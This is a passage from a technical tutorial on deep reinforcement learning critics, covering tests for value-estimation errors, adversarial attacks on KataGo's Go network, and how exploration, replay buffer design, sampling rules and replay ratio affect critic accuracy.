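The tandem experiments tested a critic by comparing its agent with an active twin, and the *DisCor* experiments used problems small enough to solve exactly. Someone who trains a single agent on a larger task usually has neither a twin nor an exact solution for comparison, but can use five other tests. The later tests detect more but need more access to the environment.

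The greedy agent's two S1–S2 critics illustrate the differences. One assigns R a value of 5 when its actual reward is 0, and the other assigns it −1 when its actual reward is 3.

| Test | R overrated | R underrated |
|---|---|---|
| TD error on the training data | 0 | 0 |
| TD error on a held-out copy of a logged transition | 0 | 0 |
| TD error on the policy's own action in S2 | −5 | 0 |
| Estimate minus actual return, from S1 | 4.5 | 0 |
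| Estimate minus actual return, after forcing R in S2 | 5 | −4 |

The bottom row is a variant of the rollout test that also tries actions the policy rejects. The fifth test deliberately searches for failures, which matters when a problem is too large to check every action this way.

### Training error and held-out transitions

The algorithm already computes the training TD error, and it helps to log the average and largest value estimates beside it. If no reward exceeds 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true value can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so an average estimate of 140 is wrong whatever the TD error is. If the TD error and the estimates keep rising together, that suggests divergence. Otherwise, the training TD error mainly indicates how well the network fits its targets, which may themselves be wrong.

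The held-out test measures the critic's loss at intervals on about 5% of new transitions, which are never used for training. A loss well above the training loss means the critic has partly memorised its data. Neighbouring moments of an episode are nearly identical, so a random 5% of transitions will closely resemble training examples. Holding out whole episodes is therefore a stricter test, and neither version needs a simulator.

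The held-out loss misses any error in the target. For example, on a held-out copy of the transition from S1, it compares an estimate of 4.5 with a target of 4.5, so the loss is zero.

### The current policy's actions in old states

The next test replaces the recorded action with the one the policy would take now. It needs a simulator that can return to a stored state:

1. With each held-out transition, save the simulator's complete internal state. The agent's observation may leave out velocities or contacts.
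2. At a checkpoint, restore that state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Simulate one step and record the reward and the next state.
4. Compute the critic's loss on this new transition, without training on it.

Voelcker and colleagues ran this test with TD3 on *dog walk*, a task with a simulated four-legged animal. The agent saved each transition to a validation buffer with 5% probability. At regular intervals, the researchers computed the loss on these transitions. They then reset the simulator to each validation state, simulated the current policy's action and computed the loss again.

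At a replay ratio of 1, the validation loss was higher than the training loss, and the loss on the current policy's actions was higher still. The paper plots these gaps but does not state their sizes. The order of the three losses is the informative part, because the loss compares probability distributions over 151 value bins. It is therefore not in units of reward, and it would not be zero even for a perfect critic.

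Validation and training transitions come from the same distribution, so the gap between them indicates overfitting. The validation and current-policy tests start from the same states, so the gap between them comes from the change of action. This second gap closed when Voelcker and colleagues added a model's predictions for the current policy's actions to the training data, which supports this explanation.

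They also trained the agent at replay ratios of 1, 8 and 16, and overestimation grew with the ratio. But they compared the three losses only at a ratio of 1. The evidence that more updates make the critic worse on new actions is therefore indirect, since overestimation can grow for other reasons. The value bins also capped the estimates at 150 or 300, depending on how many steps each action lasted. A critic without a cap could overestimate further.

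This test still measures TD error, so it can miss errors that the present and next estimates share. The test states come from older policies and may not include states the current policy has begun to visit. The test also skips actions that the current policy doesn't choose, which is why it doesn't detect that R is underrated.

Nobody can restore a real robot's earlier state exactly. A learned model can simulate the step instead, but its errors will affect the measurement.

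### Estimates against actual returns

A rollout, or run of the policy in the environment, gives a direct check on the value error. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) used periodic evaluation phases to do this. For every state-action pair in every completed episode, they calculated the critic's estimate minus the discounted return that followed, then averaged the differences. Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except *Montezuma's Revenge*.

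The comparison is fair only if the evaluation runs the policy whose value the critic estimates, without exploration noise if the targets assume none, and scales and clips rewards as in training. If the critic's targets bootstrap past time limits, the observed return omits rewards that the estimate includes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, excluding state-action pairs from the last 460 steps before a time limit keeps the omitted part below 1% of the largest possible value.

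Pairs from the same episode share most of their rewards, so the number of episodes determines the precision. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 20, their average over 25 episodes has a standard error of 4.

Errors of opposite sign can also cancel in an average. A critic that is 10 too high in half the states and 10 too low in the rest has an average error of zero, so a test should report the mean absolute difference as well as the signed one. Low bias doesn't guarantee a high score. Nagarajan and colleagues compared a version with two fully separate critics to one whose critics shared layers. The version with separate critics overestimated less and often underestimated, but it scored 23% above Double DQN in aggregate, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers.

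The same rollout can show where an error comes from. The earlier formula for the value error as a sum of discounted TD errors also holds exactly for each recorded episode if the estimate after the final step is set to zero. A plot of $\gamma^t\delta_t$ against time, where $\delta_t$ is the TD error at step $t$ computed from the rollout's own rewards and actions, therefore shows which steps account for the gap. In the S1–S2 rollout, the TD error is 0 at S1 and −5 at R, so R accounts for the whole overestimate of 4.5. In a random environment, chance also produces TD errors, so only a pattern that recurs across episodes points to the critic.

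Ordinary rollouts need no reset, but they cover only the states and actions that the current policy produces. With a resettable simulator, the test can start from old states in the replay buffer, force a different first action and then follow the policy. Without one, the agent can act normally for a random number of steps, take one random action and then return to its policy. This detects that the critic underrates R, but it also makes the agent take some bad actions, which may rule it out on expensive hardware.

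A critic can pass even this version of the test while its agent performs badly. In the stuck DDPG runs, the critic's estimates were correct for the current policy, so forcing any single action and then following that policy would have confirmed them. After a forced step to the right, the agent would still have had to change a later action to reach the reward. Rollouts can confirm that the critic values the current policy correctly, but they don't measure how much a better policy could earn.

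### Disagreement between critics

Rollouts are slow, and each one checks few state-action pairs. An ensemble of critics trained from different random initial weights gives a rough check of any pair without using the environment. Their estimates should be similar where the data determine the value, and may differ elsewhere. If two critics differ by $d$ at a pair, at least one of them is wrong by $d/2$ or more.

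Agreement gives no such guarantee. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, point out that disagreement measures only the difference between the critics' errors. Suppose both errors contain a shared part $c$, and each critic adds its own part, $e_1$ or $e_2$. Then

$$Q_1 - Q_2 = e_1 - e_2, \qquad \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - Q^\pi = c + \frac{e_1+e_2}{2}$$

The shared part cancels in the disagreement but remains in full in the average estimate.

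Common training methods such as TD3 and SAC produce shared errors because they train both critics on the same target. Suppose the two critics rate R at 5 and 5.2, and the policy takes R. The target at S1 is $0.9 \times \min(5, 5.2) = 4.5$ for both, so they learn the same value at S1, which is 4.5 above the policy's true value. Their disagreement at R is only 0.2, so it also gives little warning of the error.

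Zou and colleagues built a test function that partly reproduces this problem. The true value of action $x$ is $1 - x^2$. Near $x = 0.55$, where the true value is about 0.70, one critic overestimates by 0.45 and the other by 0.225. They differ by only 0.225, but their average is 0.34 too high, which puts it above 1, the true value of the best action. An extra critic is useful as a check only if its errors are different, as with a third critic here, whose error lies elsewhere and whose estimate near $x = 0.55$ is about right.

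*CARE-VI* uses the disagreement between two critics when it compares candidate actions for the training target. The critics' estimates can be close by chance or because of a shared fluctuation, so it adds a minimum uncertainty, calibrated in advance. A minimum of 0.05 passed every check the researchers ran against simulated noise, including noise common to both critics. That calibration covers random fluctuations of a known size, but it would not reveal a systematic error of 4.5 at S1.

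The Atari results of Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that two critics make less similar errors when they share fewer layers and less data. Overestimation was highest when the critics shared all hidden layers, lower when they shared only the image-processing layers, and lowest when they were separate networks. Giving each critic its own half of the data reduced overestimation further, but substantially lowered the scores of the separate networks. An additional critic used only for testing does not have to guide the agent, so it can have its own targets and, if possible, independently gathered data.

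Disagreement is worth checking against a few hundred forced-action rollouts before relying on it. If state-action pairs with high disagreement also have large value errors, testers can use disagreement to choose which pairs to test next. Low disagreement does not justify ending the tests.

### Searching for a failure

All these tests use states and actions that someone chose in advance or that the agent encountered. One can instead search for the states and actions where the critic is least accurate.

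The search that takes the least compute varies only the action and needs only the critic. Voelcker and colleagues used projected gradient steps, a standard method for finding small input changes that greatly alter a network's output. The search starts at the policy's action, follows the critic's gradient, and pulls the action back whenever it leaves a small allowed neighbourhood. They measured how much the critic's estimate changed.

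They applied this to critics for three simulated humanoid tasks at a replay ratio of 1. Estimates changed more under these perturbations when the critics were trained without model-generated data. This was true throughout training on the running task, and in the middle of training on standing and walking. The result fits their view that the actor searches almost adversarially for overrated actions, although the actor can move much further than this test allows.

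A critic's estimate can change sharply between two similar actions and still be correct, because a small change of action can make a real robot fall. Running both actions in a simulator and comparing the returns shows whether the difference is real. A smooth critic may also be wrong, for instance by the same amount everywhere.

Searching over states takes more work, and the Go program KataGo is the most thoroughly studied case. KataGo is very strong. The top-ranked human player had a two-stone handicap when he beat it 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo's network estimates the probability of winning from a position, and it is trained to predict the results of complete games that KataGo plays against itself. Bootstrapping cannot explain the network's errors, because the training targets contain no later estimates. The errors occur in positions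 that rarely arise in self-play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversarial agent to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones with more search. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

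The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often changed only one move before the capture.

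Part of that gap may reflect the change of opponent. KataGo's estimate predicts the result against a copy of itself, which might also have missed the capture. If so, the estimate would be accurate for self-play but wrong against an opponent that finds the capture. Similarly, a critic can be accurate for its current policy but wrong about better ones.

People had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. After the adversary found it, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

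The method can also be used on tasks without an opponent. A second agent could control the first 20 steps from an ordinary start and then hand over to the policy under test. The second agent's reward would be the critic's estimate at the handover minus the return that follows. Every state found this way is reachable, so the search doesn't waste effort on errors in impossible states. It needs many episodes with a fixed copy of the policy, so in practice it needs a simulator.

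### How KataGo's defences have fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search, but it regained much of its success after more training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small patches. The table shows results for adversaries trained against the defended program.

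| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Some attacks became much less effective. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Another exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions.

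Each defended program did well against the attacks it had trained on. A fixed set of known failures soon becomes training data in effect, so testers have to retrain the adversary after each repair, because passing a test on known failures is weak evidence about new ones.

A failed search is also weak evidence. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against their own opponents, but the final adversary beat the same opponents. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Without the final adversary, their poor results could have been mistaken for progress by the opponents.

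*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more favourable result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games starting from ring positions, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used the original adversary, and a newly trained one might do better.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions training on particular blind spots through 2025. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here* says that KataGo has released a stronger network based on transformers. Since the earlier vision transformer was vulnerable, the new network needs its own adversarial test.

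### From symptoms to the next test

The measurements are most useful together, because a reassuring result from one can narrow down the cause of a bad result from another.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and estimates keep rising, past the largest possible value | Divergence | Freeze the policy and continue training the critic; if the estimates settle, the changing policy contributes |
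| Held-out loss far above training loss | Overfitting to the buffer | Repeat with fewer updates per step |
| Loss on the current policy's actions far above held-out loss | Old states lack data on those actions | Roll out both the recorded and the current action from the same states |
| Low TD errors everywhere, but estimates far from returns | Small errors of the same sign that add up | Plot discounted TD errors along the rollouts |
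| Critics agree, but estimates are far from returns | Error shared through targets, data or layers | Train a separate critic on independent data |
| Estimates match returns, but the agent scores poorly | Underrated actions or a stuck actor | Force other actions, singly and in short sequences |
| Good average score with rare, severe failures | Errors in rarely visited states | Train an adversary to reach such states |

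Suppose a TD3 agent learns to walk in a simulator, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. The following measurements are invented.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute TD error on training data | 0.4 |
| The same on held-out episodes | 0.5 |
| The same for the current policy's actions in the held-out states | 2.1 |
| Mean estimate and mean return in the current policy's episodes | 62 and 41 |
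| Mean disagreement between the two critics in those episodes | 0.3 |
| Estimate and return from old states, current action first | 70 and 35 |
| Estimate and return from old states, recorded action first | 50 and 47 |

The estimates are below the limit of 100, so they pass the range check. The held-out error is close to the training error, so overfitting is probably minor. Changing only the action quadruples the TD error, which suggests that the problem is actions missing from the data. The two critics' estimates are about 21 too high but differ by only 0.3, so the critics share most of the error and their disagreement doesn't help detect it here.

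The result is clearest in the old states, where the critic's estimates are nearly right for the recorded actions but 35 too high for the current ones. The actor has switched from actions worth 47 to actions worth 35 because the critic estimates the latter at 70.

An overestimate of 21 needs an average TD error of only −0.21 per step if it is spread evenly along a long episode, so the next step is to plot the discounted TD errors from the rollouts and see where they occur. If a few recurring situations account for most of the gap, the agent is already visiting them and collecting corrective data. Repeating the measurements after another 50,000 steps would show whether training on those data is correcting the critic. The test should also check whether the agent still visits the old states. If it doesn't, further interaction may not correct the error of 35, which will keep entering the critic's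 targets.

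## Setting exploration, replay and the number of updates

A critic learns only from transitions that the agent's exploration produced, that are still in the replay buffer, and that the sampling rule selects. The settings for exploration, replay and the number of updates per step largely determine which of the critic's errors new data can correct.

### Exploration

An epsilon-greedy agent with 18 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ tries each non-greedy action on average once in 1,800 visits to a state, so it gathers little evidence about any one of them. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, give the expected number of random actions in a buffer as $\varepsilon$ times its capacity. A buffer of a million transitions would then hold about 10,000 random actions, or 560 for each of the 18 actions, spread over all the states it contains.

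| Method | Actions it tries | Actions it rarely tries |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Every action, however low its estimate | Any particular sequence of several non-greedy actions |
| Noise on the actor's action | Actions close to the actor's choice | Distant actions, even those with high estimates |
| Entropy bonus | Actions with estimates close to the highest | Actions with much lower estimates |

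Raising $\varepsilon$ improves coverage of actions but can reduce coverage of states. If reaching a state takes 50 precise moves in a row, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ completes them without a random action in 61% of attempts, compared with 0.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Action noise, as in DDPG and TD3, covers a small region. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises an action by more than 0.5 about once in 3.5 million steps. Doubling the standard deviation increases this to once in 160 steps. Coordinated changes are also rare, because the noise usually affects each joint independently. In a seven-joint arm, the noise moves every joint by more than one standard deviation, each in a specified direction, only about once in 400,000 steps. The noise that TD3 adds to its targets produces no new data.

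SAC's entropy bonus ties exploration to the estimates. If the actor could represent any distribution, the best one for SAC's objective would be

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

In the S1–S2 example with R underrated, the estimates are 1 for L and −1 for R. At a temperature of $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes R about once in 8 visits to S2, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ it does so only about once in 22,000. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes R once in 20 visits, however low its estimate is. The entropy bonus therefore helps more with small ranking errors than with severe underestimates. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by ten, which is one reason to let SAC adjust the temperature itself. In practice, SAC's actor usually outputs a single bell-shaped distribution, so it explores around one action and cannot favor two distant actions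 at once.

### Buffer size and the age of the data

Exploration data can be used for training only while they are in the replay buffer. Suppose $\varepsilon$ falls linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 250,000 steps and then stays there, and the buffer holds the latest million transitions. At step 1 million, the buffer contains about 134,000 random actions. By step 1.25 million, newer transitions have replaced those from the first 250,000 steps, and the buffer contains only about 10,000 random actions.

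A larger buffer covers more states and actions, but its oldest data come from older policies. Fedus and colleagues separated these effects by measuring the age of a transition as the number of updates since the agent collected it. The replay ratio, which is the number of updates per environment step, equals the age of the oldest transition divided by the buffer's capacity. The original DQN makes one update every four steps and stores a million transitions, so its oldest data are 250,000 updates old.

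They trained Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on 14 Atari games. The table arranges some of their results by replay ratio and shows the median change in score relative to the default setting.

| Replay ratio | 100,000 transitions | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −70.0% | −56.8% | −54.6% |
| 0.25 | −31.9% | 0 (default) | +28.7% |
| 0.025 | Not run | +16.9% | +18.3% |

All agents made the same number of updates, so each row used ten times as much new experience as the row above it. The extra experience accounts for an unknown part of the improvement from top to bottom. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem. At the default ratio, a larger buffer clearly helped even though its oldest data were older, but at a ratio of 0.025, making the buffer ten times larger made almost no difference.

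Fedus and colleagues found that data from newer policies generally helped, except in games with sparse rewards. With 10 million transitions in the replay buffer, reducing the age of the oldest data from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates sharply lowered scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Agents trained only on data from recent policies apparently failed to find the rare rewards.

The benefit of a larger buffer also depends on the algorithm. Going from 1 million to 10 million transitions at a fixed replay ratio improved Rainbow by 28.7% but plain DQN by only 0.1%. The researchers traced the difference to Rainbow's multi-step targets, which add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate. This is surprising because older data should harm multi-step targets more. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains that a multi-step target, unlike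 a one-step target, includes the old policy's later actions, so the age of the data biases it unless a correction is applied. For Rainbow, the benefits of the larger buffer evidently outweighed this bias.

The best replay buffer size varies by task. *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty* (2026), which applies deep reinforcement learning to steering a drill underground, settled on only 50,000 transitions. The largest buffer it tried gave the smoothest learning, but the agent adapted more slowly and performed no better in the end.

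### Weighting by age

Over a full training run, uniform sampling from a growing buffer favours early transitions, because they are available for more draws. With one update per step and batches of 100, a run of $T$ steps uses the transition from step $t$ about $100\,\ln(T/t)$ times on average. In a run of a million steps, this is 460 times for the transition from step 10,000, 69 times for step 500,000 and once for step 990,000.

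In *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, Fan and Ramadge (2021) derive a bound on the critic's error that has three parts: the TD error on the data, the mismatch between old and current policies, and sampling variance. Training directly reduces only the TD error. Sampling each transition in proportion to 1/age makes the expected number of uses almost equal across transitions, which reduces both the mismatch and the variance. However, the bound averages over actions that past policies took, so it does not directly limit the error on the current policy's actions.

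Literal 1/age weighting would give the newest of a million transitions about 7% of all draws. An earlier scheme, "emphasizing recent experience", avoids this extreme. After each episode, it makes a series of updates, drawing from a steadily smaller set of recent transitions but never from fewer than 5,000. With the suggested settings and a million stored transitions, the last update draws from the latest 18,000. Fan and Ramadge show that, over the whole series, this sampling is close to 1/age weighting. With SAC on five simulated robots, both methods outperformed uniform sampling on every task. These tasks give frequent rewards, so the results do not rule out the problem that using only recent data caused on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

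### Compressing the buffer

Keeping only every tenth transition saves memory but loses coverage, as Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) show in *Endpoint Replay*. If the buffer keeps the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ but drops the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the target for $s_0$ still uses the estimate at $s_1$, which no update corrects. They call such a target "unanchored". The problem resembles that of missing actions, except that the next state is missing as well.

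They solve this by storing jumps of ten steps. Each jump records the discounted sum of ten rewards and ends where the next jump begins, so the buffer contains training data for every next state. In a test on data from one fixed policy, a critic trained on isolated transitions diverged, while one trained on the same number of linked jumps learned accurate values.

Jumps from older policies tend to understate what the current policy could achieve. Panahi and colleagues therefore give positive errors more weight than negative ones when training on these jumps. This works best in nearly deterministic environments, because elsewhere a positive error may come from good luck rather than better actions, and the weighting treats both the same.

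On 12 Atari games, they compared the method with a standard buffer of a million transitions:

- With 10,000 recent transitions and 90,000 jumps, it beat the standard buffer in six games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five.
- With 10,000 of each, it fell somewhat short overall, though it did at least as well in five games.

The larger version reaches back about 910,000 steps, nearly as far as the standard buffer, but the smaller one reaches back only 110,000. The shorter history may explain part of the shortfall.

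### Replaying rare situations

A competent agent fills its replay buffer with routine transitions. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) samples unusual transitions more often, identifying them from the stored data alone. The simplest version finds the state variable with the most extreme outliers and scores each transition by the squared distance of that variable from its mean. It then draws part of each batch from the top tenth of scores and the rest uniformly.

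They tested this on a fixed log from a grid world in which only 5% of transitions came from a corridor and a side room. The errors are root-mean-square differences from the exact optimal values.

| Sampling | Success from the rare region | Value error, rare region | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88.2% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Priority by TD error | 88.8% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Three quarters from the top tenth | 98.9% | 1.58 | 0.87 |

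The data covered the rare region only sparsely, and extra training on those data halved the critic's error there. The error in the main room nearly tripled, but the agent still reached the goal.

Whether scoring helps depends on what is scored. In a second task, a simulated arm pushed an object to a goal, and in rare cases an obstacle stood in the way. No single variable identified these cases. Scoring individual transitions and drawing part of each batch from the top-scoring tenth lowered success in these cases from 49% to 45% or less. Scoring stretches of 24 transitions by the object's position relative to the goal raised success to 69%. With labels identifying the rare cases, success was 74%. None of these schemes can help with state-action pairs that are missing from the buffer.

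### Priority by TD error

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replays transitions with large TD errors more often, on the grounds that the agent has more to learn from them. As *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) sets out, the probability of drawing transition $i$ from $N$ transitions and the weight of its update are

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}}, \qquad w_i = \big(N\,P(i)\big)^{-\beta}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

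Here $\delta_i$ is the TD error when training last used the transition, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The exponent $\alpha$, which is unrelated to SAC's temperature, sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling, and $\beta$ sets how far the weights correct for uneven sampling. At $\beta = 1$ the average update is the same as under uniform sampling, since $P(i)\,w_i = 1/N$. Saxena and Scheinker found that full correction also cancelled the benefit of their method.

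A large TD error shows that an estimate disagrees with its target, but the target may be wrong. Suppose the S1–S2 critic starts with the correct estimate of 0.9 for (S1, $a$) but overrates R at 5, and R is missing from the buffer. The target for S1 is then 4.5, so its TD error is 3.6, while the error for L is zero. Prioritized replay therefore trains mostly on S1 and replaces a correct estimate with a wrong one sooner than uniform sampling would. In a longer problem, the state before S1 would then have a large TD error, and prioritized replay would carry the mistake further back.

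Once the agent has tried R, priority helps training correct the error quickly, because the new transition has a TD error of −5 and a correct target. But *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) notes that priorities can go stale, since the algorithm recomputes a TD error only when it replays the transition. When rewards are random, a transition whose TD error comes from chance alone keeps its priority indefinitely.

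### DisCor's weights

To derive DisCor's weights, which favour transitions with accurate targets, Kumar and colleagues ask which distribution of training data would leave the smallest value error under the current policy after the next round. Their approximate solution is

$$p_k(s,a) \propto e^{-|Q_k - Q^*|(s,a)}\;\big|Q_k - \mathcal{T}^*Q_{k-1}\big|(s,a)$$

where $\mathcal{T}^*Q_{k-1}$ holds the targets computed from the previous critic. Like prioritized replay, this favours pairs with a large TD error, but only if the new estimate will be close to the best achievable value.

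Neither $Q^*$ nor the new critic $Q_k$ is available when the algorithm has to choose the weights. Since $Q^* = \mathcal{T}^*Q^*$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|Q_k - Q^*| \;\le\; |Q_k - \mathcal{T}^*Q_{k-1}| + |\mathcal{T}^*Q_{k-1} - \mathcal{T}^*Q^*|$$

The first term on the right is the error in fitting the targets. The second is the error in the targets themselves, which comes from the discounted value errors at the next states. Repeating the argument round after round leads to an estimate that the algorithm can compute:

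$$\hat\Delta_k(s,a) = |Q_k - \mathcal{T}^*Q_{k-1}|(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\hat\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

with $a'$ chosen by the previous policy. For a strict upper bound, Kumar and colleagues have to add a term that depends on how far past policies were from the optimal one. This term can be very large, but it is the same for every pair and so does not affect the relative weights. They also replace the unknown fitting error of the coming round with constants taken from the previous round. After removing all constants, the weight is

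$$w_k(s,a) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[\hat\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')]}{\tau}\right)$$

A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. The algorithm adds a second network, which learns $\hat\Delta$, to DQN or SAC:

1. Collect transitions with the current policy, add them to the buffer and draw a batch.
2. Compute the usual target $y$ for each transition, and note the next action $\hat a$ that it uses.
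3. Compute a target for the error network, $|Q_\theta(s,a) - y| + \gamma\hat\Delta_{k-1}(s',\hat a)$.
4. Compute the weights from $\hat\Delta_{k-1}(s',\hat a)$.
5. Train the critic with these weights, and the error network without them.

Suppose the agent has just tried R, and the error network correctly estimates an error of 5 for it. With $\tau = 2$, the weight of S1 is $e^{-4.5/2} \approx 0.11$, compared with 1 for L and R, which end the episode and have exact targets. Training therefore corrects R first, and the weight of S1 rises as R's error falls. Before the agent has tried R, however, the error network has no data for R and extrapolates, as the critic does, so DisCor may not lower the weight of S1 even though its target is wrong.

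Kumar and colleagues tested DisCor with SAC on six robotic manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as hammering and inserting a peg. DisCor learned faster or reached a higher success rate on most of them, while prioritized replay did poorly. On MT10, where one agent learns ten tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than SAC's. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for SAC. The gain was small on standard robot simulations that SAC already handled well.

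### Target-aligned sampling

A target can also be wrong because it is out of date. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, compare the target from the delayed target network with the one that the current network would give. Let $\bar\delta$ and $\delta$ be the corresponding TD errors. The alignment score is 1 if both have the same sign and $|\delta| \ge |\bar\delta|$. Otherwise it is

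$$\frac{|\delta|}{|\delta| + |\delta - \bar\delta|}$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. If the estimate is 10 and the delayed target is 12, a current target of 13 gives a score of 1, a current target of 11 gives 0.5, and a current target of 9 gives 0.25. The method draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores, still using the delayed targets.

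This raised the peak score of Double DQN in eight of ten Atari games, with a median gain of 38% and about 3% more training time. With SAC on six control tasks, a measure that combines learning speed and final performance rose by 10% on average, but training took 18% longer.

The researchers also tried other ways of choosing half of the larger batch on four simplified Atari games. Choosing the transitions with the largest TD errors reduced DQN's performance by 74%, and choosing those with the smallest reduced it by 97%. Ordinary prioritized replay, which is much less extreme, reduced it by 9%. Pleiss and colleagues point out that alignment does not measure uncertainty, because both networks can make the same mistake.

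The table applies the four rules to the S1–S2 example. In the middle column, S1 still has its correct estimate of 0.9. In the right-hand column, S1's estimate has settled at 4.5 before the agent tries R.

| Rule | R overrated and untried | Agent has just tried R |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Trains S1 towards 4.5 | Trains on all transitions equally |
| Priority by TD error | Trains S1 towards 4.5 faster | Corrects R first, then S1 |
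| DisCor | Depends on how the error network extrapolates to R | Corrects R first, once the error network has learned its error |
| Target alignment | Gives S1 the full score, since both networks overrate R | Gives R the full score, and S1 a lower one until the target network catches up |

None of the rules can reliably detect the error before the agent has tried R.

### The replay ratio

Standard off-policy algorithms make at most about one update per environment step, while recent methods often make around 20, according to *R2R2* (2026). More updates let the algorithm learn more from each transition, which matters when data come from a real robot. They also let the critic and actor change further before new data can correct them. In the earlier example where S1 and R share a weight, each refresh of the targets multiplies the estimate for R by 1.8, so five refreshes between new transitions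 multiply it by about 19.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the harm to overfitting on early data. They let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a task with a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on that data, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

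In another experiment, an agent with nine updates per step performed poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected adequate data but could no longer learn from them.

Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers periodically while keeping the buffer. For SAC, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. With each version at its best replay ratio, resets raised the average return over the middle half of the results from 501 to 656. An agent that learned from images improved from 569 to 762. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps, but on a real robot even a short period of poor control may be unacceptable. Emptying the buffer at each reset made performance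 much worse.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, partly dispute the overfitting account. They found that values diverged early in training, and linked this to overestimated values of unseen actions, amplified by the optimiser's momentum. Estimates then became too high even for state-action pairs in the data. To address this, they rescaled the vector of features before the critic's final layer to length 1. The final layer's output, before any constant is added, then cannot exceed $\|w\|$ for any action, where $w$ is the layer's weights. With this change, agents learned at high replay ratios without resets and did well on difficult tasks with a simulated dog.

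Nikishin and colleagues' experiments cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a reset removes both inflated values and memorised early data. Normalization works without resets, which suggests that divergence causes a large part of the harm. If a practitioner's value estimates exceed the largest possible return, normalization is the obvious first remedy. If the estimates stay within range but a fresh network learns much better from the same buffer, resets are more promising.

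*R2R2* lists other methods that make high ratios workable, including ensembles of critics, dropout, layer and batch normalization, and model-generated transitions. Restricting how the weights can change may also help. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) froze a critic's random initial weights and trained only a small correction to them. Training all the weights was more accurate in a toy problem with the true values as targets, but the most restricted correction was best with bootstrapped targets and off-policy data.

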